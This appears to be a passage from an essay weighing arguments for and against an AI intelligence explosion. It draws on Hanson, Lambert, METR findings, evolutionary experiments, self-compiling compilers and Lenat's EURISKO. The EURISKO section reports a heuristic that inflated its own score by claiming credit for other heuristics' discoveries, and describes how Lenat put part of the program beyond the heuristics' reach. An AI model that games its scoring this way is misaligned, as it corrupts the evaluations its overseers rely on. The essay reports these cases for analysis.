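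AlphaGo Zero partly answers the first point. It generated its own challenges by playing only against copies of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Bentley's point about testing is harder to dismiss. A Go program only has to win, but a general AI that changes its own learning rule might get better at some tasks and worse at others, and finding this out could take longer than making the change.

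### Hanson and the company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, doubted that progress would be concentrated in one place, but he did not think it would level off. In *Fund UberTool?*, a post from the debate, he asks readers to imagine themselves as investors considering a company called UberTool. The company has chosen a set of tools that can each help to improve the others, and it plans to spend millions on a "mutual improvement storm" among them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own developers more productive. It intends to continue until its tools are overwhelmingly powerful.

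Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor to believe this plan. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but he counts at most three bursts of such improvement in history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. None of them was the private achievement of one firm. In Hanson's view, useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and they spread as people trade, change jobs and copy each other. A company responsible for a thousandth of the world's improvements would have to become extraordinarily good at making them to do without the rest.

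Hanson's scenario is gradual compared with Yudkowsky's because many firms and machines would grow together and no single AI would pull far ahead. Growth could still be fast. In another article from 2008, *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson estimated that if a new transition resembled farming and industry in its effect on growth, the world economy might double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years.

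Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. He later distinguished three kinds of work. For a carmaker, A activity is building cars, B activity is improving the assembly line, and C activity is looking for better ways to discover such improvements. Engelbart thought organisations neglected C activity, or "improving how we improve", even though its benefits could compound.

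His group at the Stanford Research Institute used the tools it built to develop the next ones. In 1968 it publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and text editing on a shared screen, years before most people had seen anything like them. But this did not give the group a lasting lead. Other organisations adopted its ideas and turned them into successful products, much as Hanson would expect.

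Yudkowsky explained the result differently, calling Engelbart's project "insufficiently recursive". A better text editor saves a programmer some time, but it doesn't improve her brain, which still does most of the difficult work. Both explanations fit what happened, since the tools improved only a small part of the process and competitors could easily copy them. The first limit would not apply to an AI that did most of the research itself, but its owners would still have to prevent others from copying it.

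### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

*Lossy self-improvement* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes the most detailed recent argument for gradual progress. Lambert thinks that self-improvement is already under way. He writes that models are becoming central to the development of other models and that the next few years will bring socially destabilising changes, but he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He says an explosion would require models to keep producing better models in a closed loop, with each improvement larger than the last and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

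Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while good researchers do the harder job of combining many ideas to improve a model in several ways without making it worse in others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. An agent could make rapid progress on the easy part and still leave most of the work undone.

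More agents do not solve this problem in proportion to their number, because they increasingly repeat each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for the effect of speeding up only part of a task:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If agents do 80% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project gets only about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could make it at most five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines a related limit, and points out that better technology can also increase how much work researchers can usefully do in parallel.

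Finally, someone has to decide who gets the computers for experiments on the largest models. Lambert does not expect companies to hand an AI billions of dollars' worth of equipment without supervision. He considers this a minor but permanent source of delay. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies a shortage of suitable training data as another possible cause of delay.

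Lambert explains convincingly why a large increase in automated work would lead to a smaller increase in progress, but less convincingly why that progress should be linear. The 20% of the work that agents cannot speed up today might shrink to 5% with the next model, which would raise the maximum speedup in the example from five times to 20 times. His forecast depends on the human share of the work staying large, and he admits that models are already moving from speeding up software to running small experiments and choosing architectures.

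Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that progress has accelerated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Critics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

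If the estimate is right, progress has already accelerated beyond Lambert's straight line. But well-specified tasks are where he expects AI to do best, and one doubling does not show that another will follow. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself.

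### Where the critics disagree with each other

Chollet and Hanson both attribute progress to civilisation rather than to a single brilliant mind. But Chollet sees a roughly linear advance, while Hanson sees exponential growth that has sped up before and could do so again. Yudkowsky joked that even Hanson would have "a coughing fit" at the idea that all progress is roughly linear.

Lambert's predicted curve is closer to Chollet's, and both attribute the shape to friction. But Lambert thinks current methods might still produce an AI able to replace most remote workers, and that even a linear trend could therefore transform the economy. Thorstad makes no such forecast. His argument would still hold if progress were rapid over the next few years, as long as it eventually slowed.

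If AI took over more and more of the research and progress kept accelerating for many rounds, Chollet, Thorstad and Lambert would have underestimated self-improvement. Hanson could accept that result as long as the leading companies advanced together. His view would be less plausible if one laboratory kept its methods secret, as UberTool planned to, and drew steadily further ahead. Anthropic reportedly redacted METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors develop similar techniques. Such secrecy makes UberTool's strategy more realistic than it looked in 2008, although AI companies still buy their chips from outside suppliers and sell their models to the public, including people building rival models.

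## Evolution and culture as precedents

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, and human culture then produced science and computers in a tiny fraction of the time. Either could be a precedent for recursive self-improvement if it changed how it makes improvements rather than only accumulating them.

### From the first cells to science

The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and life appeared within its first billion years or so. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, and brains on the human side later grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and modern science about 400.

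The intervals may shrink so quickly partly because people tend to include more detail for recent times when they list the steps that led to themselves. The steps also had different causes, so they may not form a single accelerating process. Natural selection enlarged the brain by changing genes, whereas writing and science spread because people taught them to each other.

### Why natural selection is slow

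Natural selection works on mutations, which are random changes in DNA. They occur whether or not the organism needs them, and most do nothing or do harm. The only test of a mutation is whether its carriers leave more offspring, so each test takes a generation.

Even a useful mutation usually dies out by bad luck while it is still rare. Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations in his 2013 paper:

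chance of spreading through the whole population = 2s

time needed to spread = 2 × ln(N) / s generations

Here s is the advantage in offspring that the mutation gives its carriers, and N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading. If it spreads, it takes about 875 generations, or 17,500 years at 20 years per generation.

Many mutations can spread at the same time, but not if they depend on each other. If mutation B helps only carriers of mutation A, A must become common before selection can favour B. An engineer can design two such parts together, and can also design a part that is useless until finished, like a freely rotating wheel. Yudkowsky points out that such wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because few useful intermediate forms lead to one.

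Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, note that much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the competition between immune systems and parasites. Greater intelligence also has drawbacks, including higher energy consumption and slower maturation, which can outweigh its benefits.

### Haldane's speed limit

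In 1957, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated how quickly selection can replace one version of a gene with another throughout a species, a process called a substitution. He reasoned that carriers of the old version have to die more often, or have fewer offspring, than carriers of the new one. A species can sustain only so many of these "selective deaths". Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) reconstruct his calculation in *Substitution load revisited*.

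1. Suppose that a fraction p of a population of N already carries the new version, and that the old version adds s to the risk of death. The number of selective deaths in that generation is s × (1 − p) × N.
2. Adding these deaths up over the whole substitution gives a total that hardly depends on s, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. If the new version starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 9N for organisms with one copy of each gene and about 18N in a typical case with two copies. Haldane used 30N as a cautious figure.
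3. He assumed that selective deaths could amount to at most about 10% of the population per generation. A substitution therefore takes 30N / 0.1N = 300 generations.

If each substitution takes 300 generations of 20 years, or 6,000 years, the six million years since the split from chimpanzees allow only about 1,000 substitutions. A 1993 creationist book applied the same arithmetic to ten million years, obtained 1,667, and claimed that this was far too few to explain the differences between humans and apes. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* replies that Haldane's cost resulted partly from an invalid simplification.

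Later geneticists questioned several of his assumptions. Motoo Kimura proposed that most substitutions are neutral, spreading by chance and requiring no selective deaths. This removed the conflict between Haldane's limit and the large number of differences between species, although recent research suggests that many substitutions are adaptive. Warren Ewens objected that Haldane had compared the average individual with one that carried every beneficial version at once, which would almost certainly not exist. Ewens instead compared the average with the best individual likely to exist, and found that about 20 generations per substitution could be enough. John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards several substitutions if individuals with several inferior versions are especially likely to die.

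Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein gave the limit a sounder basis by deriving it from the finite number of surplus offspring that parents can produce. They kept the 10% figure for illustration, and their formula gives 97 generations. Matheson and colleagues then checked the 10% against data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight environments. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective, depending on the conditions. The plants did not grow in the wild, and people have far fewer children than a weed has seeds, so the result does not give a limit for humans. Matheson and colleagues conclude that no general formula for the limit exists, because it depends on when in the life cycle selection happens and on what else limits the population.

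With these alternative figures, six million years allow about 3,000 substitutions (at 97 generations each) or 15,000 (at 20), compared with Haldane's 1,000. All three numbers are small compared with the roughly three billion letters of the human genome, and they include changes to the rest of the body, from feet to immune system. If the true number is in this range, fairly few selected changes turned an ape's brain into a human one. This is slight evidence that redesigning a mind could bring large gains, although it doesn't indicate how hard those changes were to find.

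### Has evolution improved its own search?

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Sexual recombination is the most familiar change that increased it. In an asexual species, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and a descendant can have both only if one arises again in the other's line. Sex can combine them in one descendant. Modular development may have a similar effect. If the genes that shape a limb have little influence on the heart, a mutation can lengthen the leg without damaging the circulation, so a larger share of mutations could be useful.

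Both changes altered the search itself, and later generations inherited them. But they may have spread for other reasons and increased evolvability as a side effect. Wagner (2022) noted that biologists had speculated for decades about whether evolvability is an adaptation but still had little experimental evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In several of them, "mutator" strains took over. These strains have defects in DNA repair, so they mutate much more often than their ancestors. The defect does not help a cell directly, but a mutator is more likely to produce a useful mutation, and since the bacteria in this experiment do not exchange genes, the defect spreads along with it. In a related result, which Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed*, the most successful strains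 were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

A mutator acquires beneficial mutations sooner, but also accumulates more harmful ones. Once a population is well adapted, fewer beneficial mutations remain and the harmful ones matter more. In at least one of Lenski's populations, further mutations later brought the mutation rate partway back down. Adaptation sped up for a while but showed no sign of continuing to accelerate.

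In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested whether selection can produce a more targeted change. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and another that makes no cellulose. Each lineage had to mutate from the mat-forming type to the cellulose-free type within six days, and back within three. A single colony of the required type then founded the next culture, so every switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

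This procedure selected at two levels. Within a culture, the cells that grew best under the current conditions became common. Between cultures, lineages survived if their genetic history made the next switch easy.

The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages. Two groups evolved mutators, with genome-wide mutation rates 300 and 350 times the original, and a third group died out at the 48th switch. The remaining group went through 80 switches over about three years without any rise in its overall mutation rate. Its 548 mutations at first affected many genes, but one regulatory gene eventually accounted for 59% of the switches. Most of the changes in that gene added or removed an extra copy of a stretch of seven DNA letters. The extra copy disables the gene, and losing it restores the gene.

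The ability to switch improved in stages. Earlier mutations had made the cells read the gene more often, which tripled its rate of this kind of copying error. A second copy of the seven letters raised the rate by another factor of 150, because cells often miscopy repeated sequences. With six copies, the rate was about 10,000 times the original. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

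Longer repeats also made further lengthening more likely, so the process could have kept accelerating. At first, however, every lineage that had lengthened the sequence eventually went back to a single copy. Barnett and colleagues suspected that a moderate mutation rate already supplied the necessary mutants because the cultures were so large. They therefore started 32 new lineages with populations 30 times smaller and only 24 hours per switch. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

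The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) calls the study the first experimental evidence of how selection can shape genetic systems to improve their future capacity to evolve. The experiment meets the first two of the three conditions, because the source of variation changed and later generations inherited the change. It also partly meets the third, since the gains came in several stages and some of them made the next more likely. But the bacteria mainly became better at switching between two states that their ancestors had already reached many times. The wider benefit was modest. Lineages that switched to the non-mat type through the repeat picked up additional mutations in 21% of cases, compared with 6% for other switches, and some of these mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived", and its rewards were also limited, since a lineage that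 never fails to switch gains little from switching more readily.

Evolution as a whole meets the third condition less well. Sex and modular development probably sped up much of later evolution, but such changes were rare, and there is no sign that one soon led to the next. Yudkowsky himself says that the search stayed essentially the same throughout mammalian evolution. Evolution shows that a process can improve its own search without causing an explosion. It is weak evidence about a designer who deliberately tries to improve the search, because natural selection does not act deliberately.

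### What the long timescale shows

Evolution took billions of years to produce intelligence, which could mean that intelligence is very hard to produce or that natural selection is a very poor way of producing it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat this process on a computer. They estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about 10^25 neurons between them. Even a very simple simulation needs around 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron. To simulate a billion years in a single year, a computer would have to make 10^37 calculations per second (10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9). Their estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on the simulation's level of detail. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 calculations per second.

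These figures measure how much computation the search used, and a better search might have needed far less. A programmer would skip mutations that have always been lethal, and she could set tests of intelligence that get gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the timescale alone can't show how difficult the task is.

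They also raise a more fundamental problem. Because of an observer selection effect, our own existence may be very weak evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life, or that it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because nobody is there to ask on the others.

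Philosophers disagree about how much the effect hides. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, since everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. On the rival view, your existence was already 100 times as likely after tails, which cancels the difference and leaves the odds even. The rival view, applied to planets, strongly favours theories on which minds like ours are common, and therefore not very hard to evolve. Many people will find it suspicious that the view favours these theories almost regardless of the biological evidence.

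Anyone who prefers the first view needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Our existence guarantees intelligence only in our own line. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants did too, from later common ancestors. So evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system was probably not extraordinarily hard. But the common ancestor might have had a rare kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and slides by Shulman leave open the possibility that the last step to human intelligence was the hard one.

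The timing of that last step suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer than that. The few who succeed by luck will spend about as long on a lock that normally takes a hundred hours as on one that normally takes ten, and their five successes will be spread fairly evenly over the available time. If evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps, they should be spread over the Earth's history in the same way. The few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, and modern humans are too short to fit this pattern. Yudkowsky concludes that this step was about as easy as it looks, so he can use it as evidence.

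### Brain growth as evidence about returns

Yudkowsky argues, partly from fossils, that human ancestors did not take longer and longer to make each advance in intelligence. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. Brain size appears to have grown over time at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

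He supports this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brought little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, for example to the immune system. But hominin brains grew, so better "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

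He takes this record as support for his argument from recursion. If steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, he reasons, a mind that improves itself should produce accelerating ones.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection probably concentrated more on the brain as hominins came to depend on their wits, so some of the apparent acceleration may reflect stronger selection rather than better returns. He replies that returns can't have fallen very far, because mutations would then have brought only tiny advantages, which rarely spread, and evolution would have stalled. But selection depends on the number of surviving children. In a species whose members compete by outwitting each other, a slightly better brain could bring a large reproductive advantage even if it was barely better at solving problems. Yudkowsky recognizes that sexual selection could have this effect, but he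 considers it a strained explanation for the whole record.

The argument makes it less plausible that every further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size, along with better organisation, was enough to produce human intelligence. The argument gives much less support to an intelligence explosion. Brain size is a crude measure of ability, and surviving among other hominins takes different abilities from designing minds. The growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent history. Difficult births may explain this, or the benefits may have levelled off, but we can't tell which from the fossils.

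### Pope's reply: what changed was passing on knowledge

AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. Some AI safety researchers predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, and cite the rise of humans as an example. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

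Most of what animals learn disappears when they die. They pass on their genes, and a few species also teach their young. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Humans pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only 1/10,000 of it survives, that leaves about 120,000 updates' worth for each step of evolution. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. In his account, brains had been improving smoothly, and human capabilities jumped when learning began to accumulate across generations.

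The number is only illustrative. One generation of natural selection acts on a whole population and many genes at once, so it is not obviously equivalent to a single update in one brain. But the explanation fits the dates better than brain growth does. Brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or wrote, and technology advanced fastest when brains were hardly changing.

If Pope is right, much of the human advantage over chimpanzees was a one-time gain, since a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. Yudkowsky had considered this objection in 2013 and replied that knowledge and brains work together, and that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one mind to another would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans had gained all they could from communication, given how slow speech and writing are.

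Both are partly right. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and have accumulated very little, so the brain clearly mattered. But human achievements also reflect thousands of years of other people's work, so their size doesn't measure how much better the human brain is. Using the Moon landing as evidence of what a fourfold larger brain can do counts most of the benefit twice, once for the brain and once for that accumulated work.

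Pope then argues that AI has no similar untapped gain. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of models, deleting what each has learned, and keeping only a small change to the design. He says fast progress could still come from two feedback loops, in which AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human transition. His argument therefore removes evolution as evidence for a sudden jump but leaves open whether AI can improve its successors.

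### Culture as improvement with almost unchanged brains

Through culture, people accumulated knowledge and also changed how they accumulated it. Speech let them learn from events they had not seen. Writing preserved knowledge without anyone having to remember it, and printing made copies cheap enough for scholars in different countries to check the same text. Scientists developed controlled experiments and published their methods, which made it easier to discard false ideas. Later generations inherited these changes and used them to make further ones. Yudkowsky notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the ability to share knowledge was a single threshold.

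Human brains changed little in the meantime, though they did not stop evolving. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began, but much of that change may have involved traits such as milk digestion and the adaptation of skin colour to latitude. Learning can also influence which genes spread, through the Baldwin effect, but explaining the difference between a medieval scholar and a modern physicist does not require a new kind of brain.

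Whether culture meets the three conditions depends on what counts as the improver. If it is a community of people with their books, instruments and methods, the improver has changed several times, and each change has helped produce others. That makes culture the best natural precedent. If the improver is the individual brain, culture fails the first condition, because no discovery has yet given people a substantially different brain.

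It is also hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from better methods. The population has grown more than 800-fold, from fewer than ten million before farming to more than eight billion now, and that many more people would probably have made more discoveries even with the old methods. Better farming and medicine made this growth possible, so earlier discoveries did speed up later ones, but partly by adding more minds of the same kind.

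## Compilers, EURISKO and chip design as precedents

Culture improved its methods while the brains that used them stayed much the same. In computing, a tool can also work directly on itself. Programmers have run compilers on the compilers' own source code since around 1960. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. Engineers have long designed new chips on computers built with older chips.

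### A compiler that compiles itself

Most programs have many correct translations into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler looks for a fast one. For example, if a loop calculates the same product a million times, the compiler can move the calculation before the loop so that the processor does it once.

A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code. Suppose programmers have an old compiler that produces slow code, and they write the source code for a better one.

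1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, A, contains all the new optimisations and therefore produces fast code. But A itself runs slowly, because the old compiler translated it.
2. A translates the same source code, which takes 10 minutes. The result, B, contains the same optimisations as A and also runs fast.
3. B translates the source code once more. This takes only 5 minutes, and the resulting file is identical to B.

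A and B are translations of the same source code, so they give the same output for any input, and differ only in speed. In the last two steps they received the same input. B was A's output, so it must be B's output too:

B(source) = A(source) = B

A fourth pass would also take 5 minutes and return B. The compiler became twice as fast, but this only made the translation finish sooner. The process supplied no new information about how to make programs faster.

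Yampolskiy's hypothetical compiler reaches its fixed point only after several passes. This can happen if the compiler has limited time to search for optimisations, because a faster version then gets through more of the search. Yudkowsky considered such a compiler in 2008. If a compiler that is 20% faster also finds 20% more optimisation, each gain is a fifth of the one before, so its speed rises to 1.2 times the original, then 1.24, then 1.248, and never passes 1.25.

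The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use the fixed point as a test. The computer's existing compiler builds the first stage of GCC, which builds the second, which builds the third. The build procedure then compares the second and third stages and reports an error if they differ in anything but incidental details such as timestamps, so a compiler that kept changing from one generation to the next would fail.

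### Specialisers and profiles

In 1971, the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described a more elaborate kind of self-application. It uses a specialiser, a program that takes a program with two inputs, fixes the value of one input, and writes a faster version for that value. Given a program that calculates xⁿ and the value n = 3, a specialiser might return a program that calculates x × x × x.

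One program with two inputs is an interpreter, which executes other programs directly instead of translating them first. Its inputs are the program to be executed and the data for that program. Futamura saw that a specialiser could do three things with it, now known as the Futamura projections:

spec(interpreter, program) = translated program

spec(spec, interpreter) = compiler

spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator

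In the third Futamura projection, the specialiser specialises itself to produce a compiler generator, a program that can turn any interpreter into a compiler. Neil Jones and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen produced one this way in the mid-1980s, rather than writing it by hand.

The process then stops. The compiler generator takes a program p and returns spec(spec, p), so when p is the specialiser, it returns spec(spec, spec), which is the compiler generator again. Each projection saves time by doing some work in advance, but it can only use the techniques that people put into the specialiser.

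New information can produce a further gain. In profile-guided optimisation, programmers run a program on typical tasks and record which parts the processor uses most, and the compiler uses this record to arrange the code better. GCC can optimise itself this way, which made version 3.3 compile C programs about 7% faster, according to its installation guide. But the faster GCC does the same work in the same order, so a second record would look much like the first and bring little or no further gain.

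Compilers have improved over the decades because people invented new optimisations. In 1998, Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research roughly estimated how much these had sped up programs. He supposed that switching on all of a compiler's optimisations makes a typical program about four times faster, and that they had taken 36 years to develop. That is one doubling every 18 years, or about 4% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. This estimate, known as "Proebsting's law", ignores other benefits of compilers, such as letting people program in more convenient languages. Still, compiler researchers could use better compilers throughout those 36 years, and their progress remained slow. A faster compiler lets researchers test an optimisation sooner, but doesn't help them much in thinking of one.

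In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to compilers and argued that this kind of self-improvement works only up to a point. According to the essay's subtitle, the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, "will probably never come" (quoted in Locus' *Blinks*, 2021). The comparison fits any system that applies a fixed set of techniques to itself, but it is less convincing for an AI that can run experiments, because the results may contain information that neither the AI nor its designers had.

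When a compiler compiles itself, it changes the program that will do the next compilation, but repeating the process brings no further gains. Compilers have improved repeatedly over their history, but human programmers made nearly all of those improvements. Neither case is a precedent for recursive self-improvement by a machine, although self-compilation shows exactly how such a process can stop.

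### How EURISKO revised its own heuristics

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), an earlier program that Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of an interesting concept. It modified and combined its concepts and kept the promising results. It arrived at the natural numbers, then arithmetic, then prime numbers. But after about 200 discoveries it began to produce useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

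Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly on numbers. Adding new ones by hand helped slightly. He then decided that the program should find new heuristics itself, and *EURISKO* (1983) explains how he made it do so. EURISKO stored each concept as a record with many labelled slots, and it stored heuristics in the same form. A heuristic that could modify a concept could therefore also modify another heuristic, or itself.

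Lenat describes one sequence of changes in detail.

1. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO put this task on its agenda.
2. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true. EURISKO made a more general version by replacing "and" with "or", so that any one of the conditions was enough.
3. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it.
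4. EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. EURISKO tried these rules out cautiously, kept records of their performance, and eventually made this one permanent.

EURISKO improved its own way of improving heuristics and kept the improvement for later use. Yudkowsky therefore called it more recursive, in an important sense, than human beings or natural selection.

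### The Traveller contests

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to build a fleet of spaceships. A fleet can contain up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose, such as the thickness of its armour. Good designs matter more than clever tactics. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to EURISKO by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships.

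EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and looked for rules to explain why one had beaten another. It then used these rules to guide further changes. By Johnson's account, it simulated about 10,000 battles. One of the most general rules it found was that the best choice in this game was usually near, but not at, an extreme.

EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the 1981 national tournament, most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships while sinking 19 of the opponent's 20, and its remaining 46 ships then sank the last one. Lenat, who had never played the game before, won the tournament easily.

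EURISKO's fleet exploited flaws in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on each, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of EURISKO's specific designs were now illegal or useless, but its general heuristics still worked. The program produced a very different fleet, mostly fast ships without armour, and won again. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year. He also said the organisers threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

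The second victory is the best evidence from the contests that EURISKO had become a better designer, but it isn't conclusive, because Lenat had also had a year to learn about the game. His paper reports no test in which an earlier version of EURISKO, without the 1981 heuristics, worked on the 1982 rules for the same length of time.

A clearer test of EURISKO was a simulation of biological evolution in which animals competed and the winners produced mutated offspring. Lenat says that the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but did so quickly when EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations. One heuristic was that if two traits had changed together in successful animals, a mutation in one should make a mutation in the other more likely. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, all useful in the cold. The heuristics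 improved the search, but the comparison does not show whether they also led to better ways of finding heuristics.

### How much was Lenat's work?

Lenat ran EURISKO overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He said the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some of them and spotted errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

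The online post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that crediting EURISKO with even 40% of the win is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software, and that EURISKO was mainly a tool for simulations too tedious to do by hand. These percentages are guesses. Measuring how much the self-revision contributed would require running the same simulator with fixed heuristics and the same amount of help from Lenat.

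Other researchers had little opportunity to reproduce EURISKO's results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) criticized Lenat for never releasing the source code and said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had reproduced the results. Copies of the code have since turned up in a public archive. The problem began with EURISKO's predecessor, AM, which the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it worked and why it stopped. Lenat did try to answer these questions himself, which Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) described as unusual in AI research.

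### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO could revise its heuristics, but it could not successfully revise the program that ran them. Lenat stored this control code in a form that EURISKO could edit, hoping it would make useful changes. He reports that these edits always caused bugs. EURISKO did occasionally speed up parts of its own code by replacing one test for equality with a faster one, but most such changes were useless or harmful.

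Self-revision also allowed EURISKO to corrupt its own standards. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Lenat could not rely on ordinary safeguards, since the heuristics could have modified those too, so he eventually put a small part of the program beyond their reach, which was necessary for further improvement.

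Lenat attributes the stalling to how such programs represent what they know. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, it defined a set of sets as a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout the definition, it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to code that long usually breaks it.

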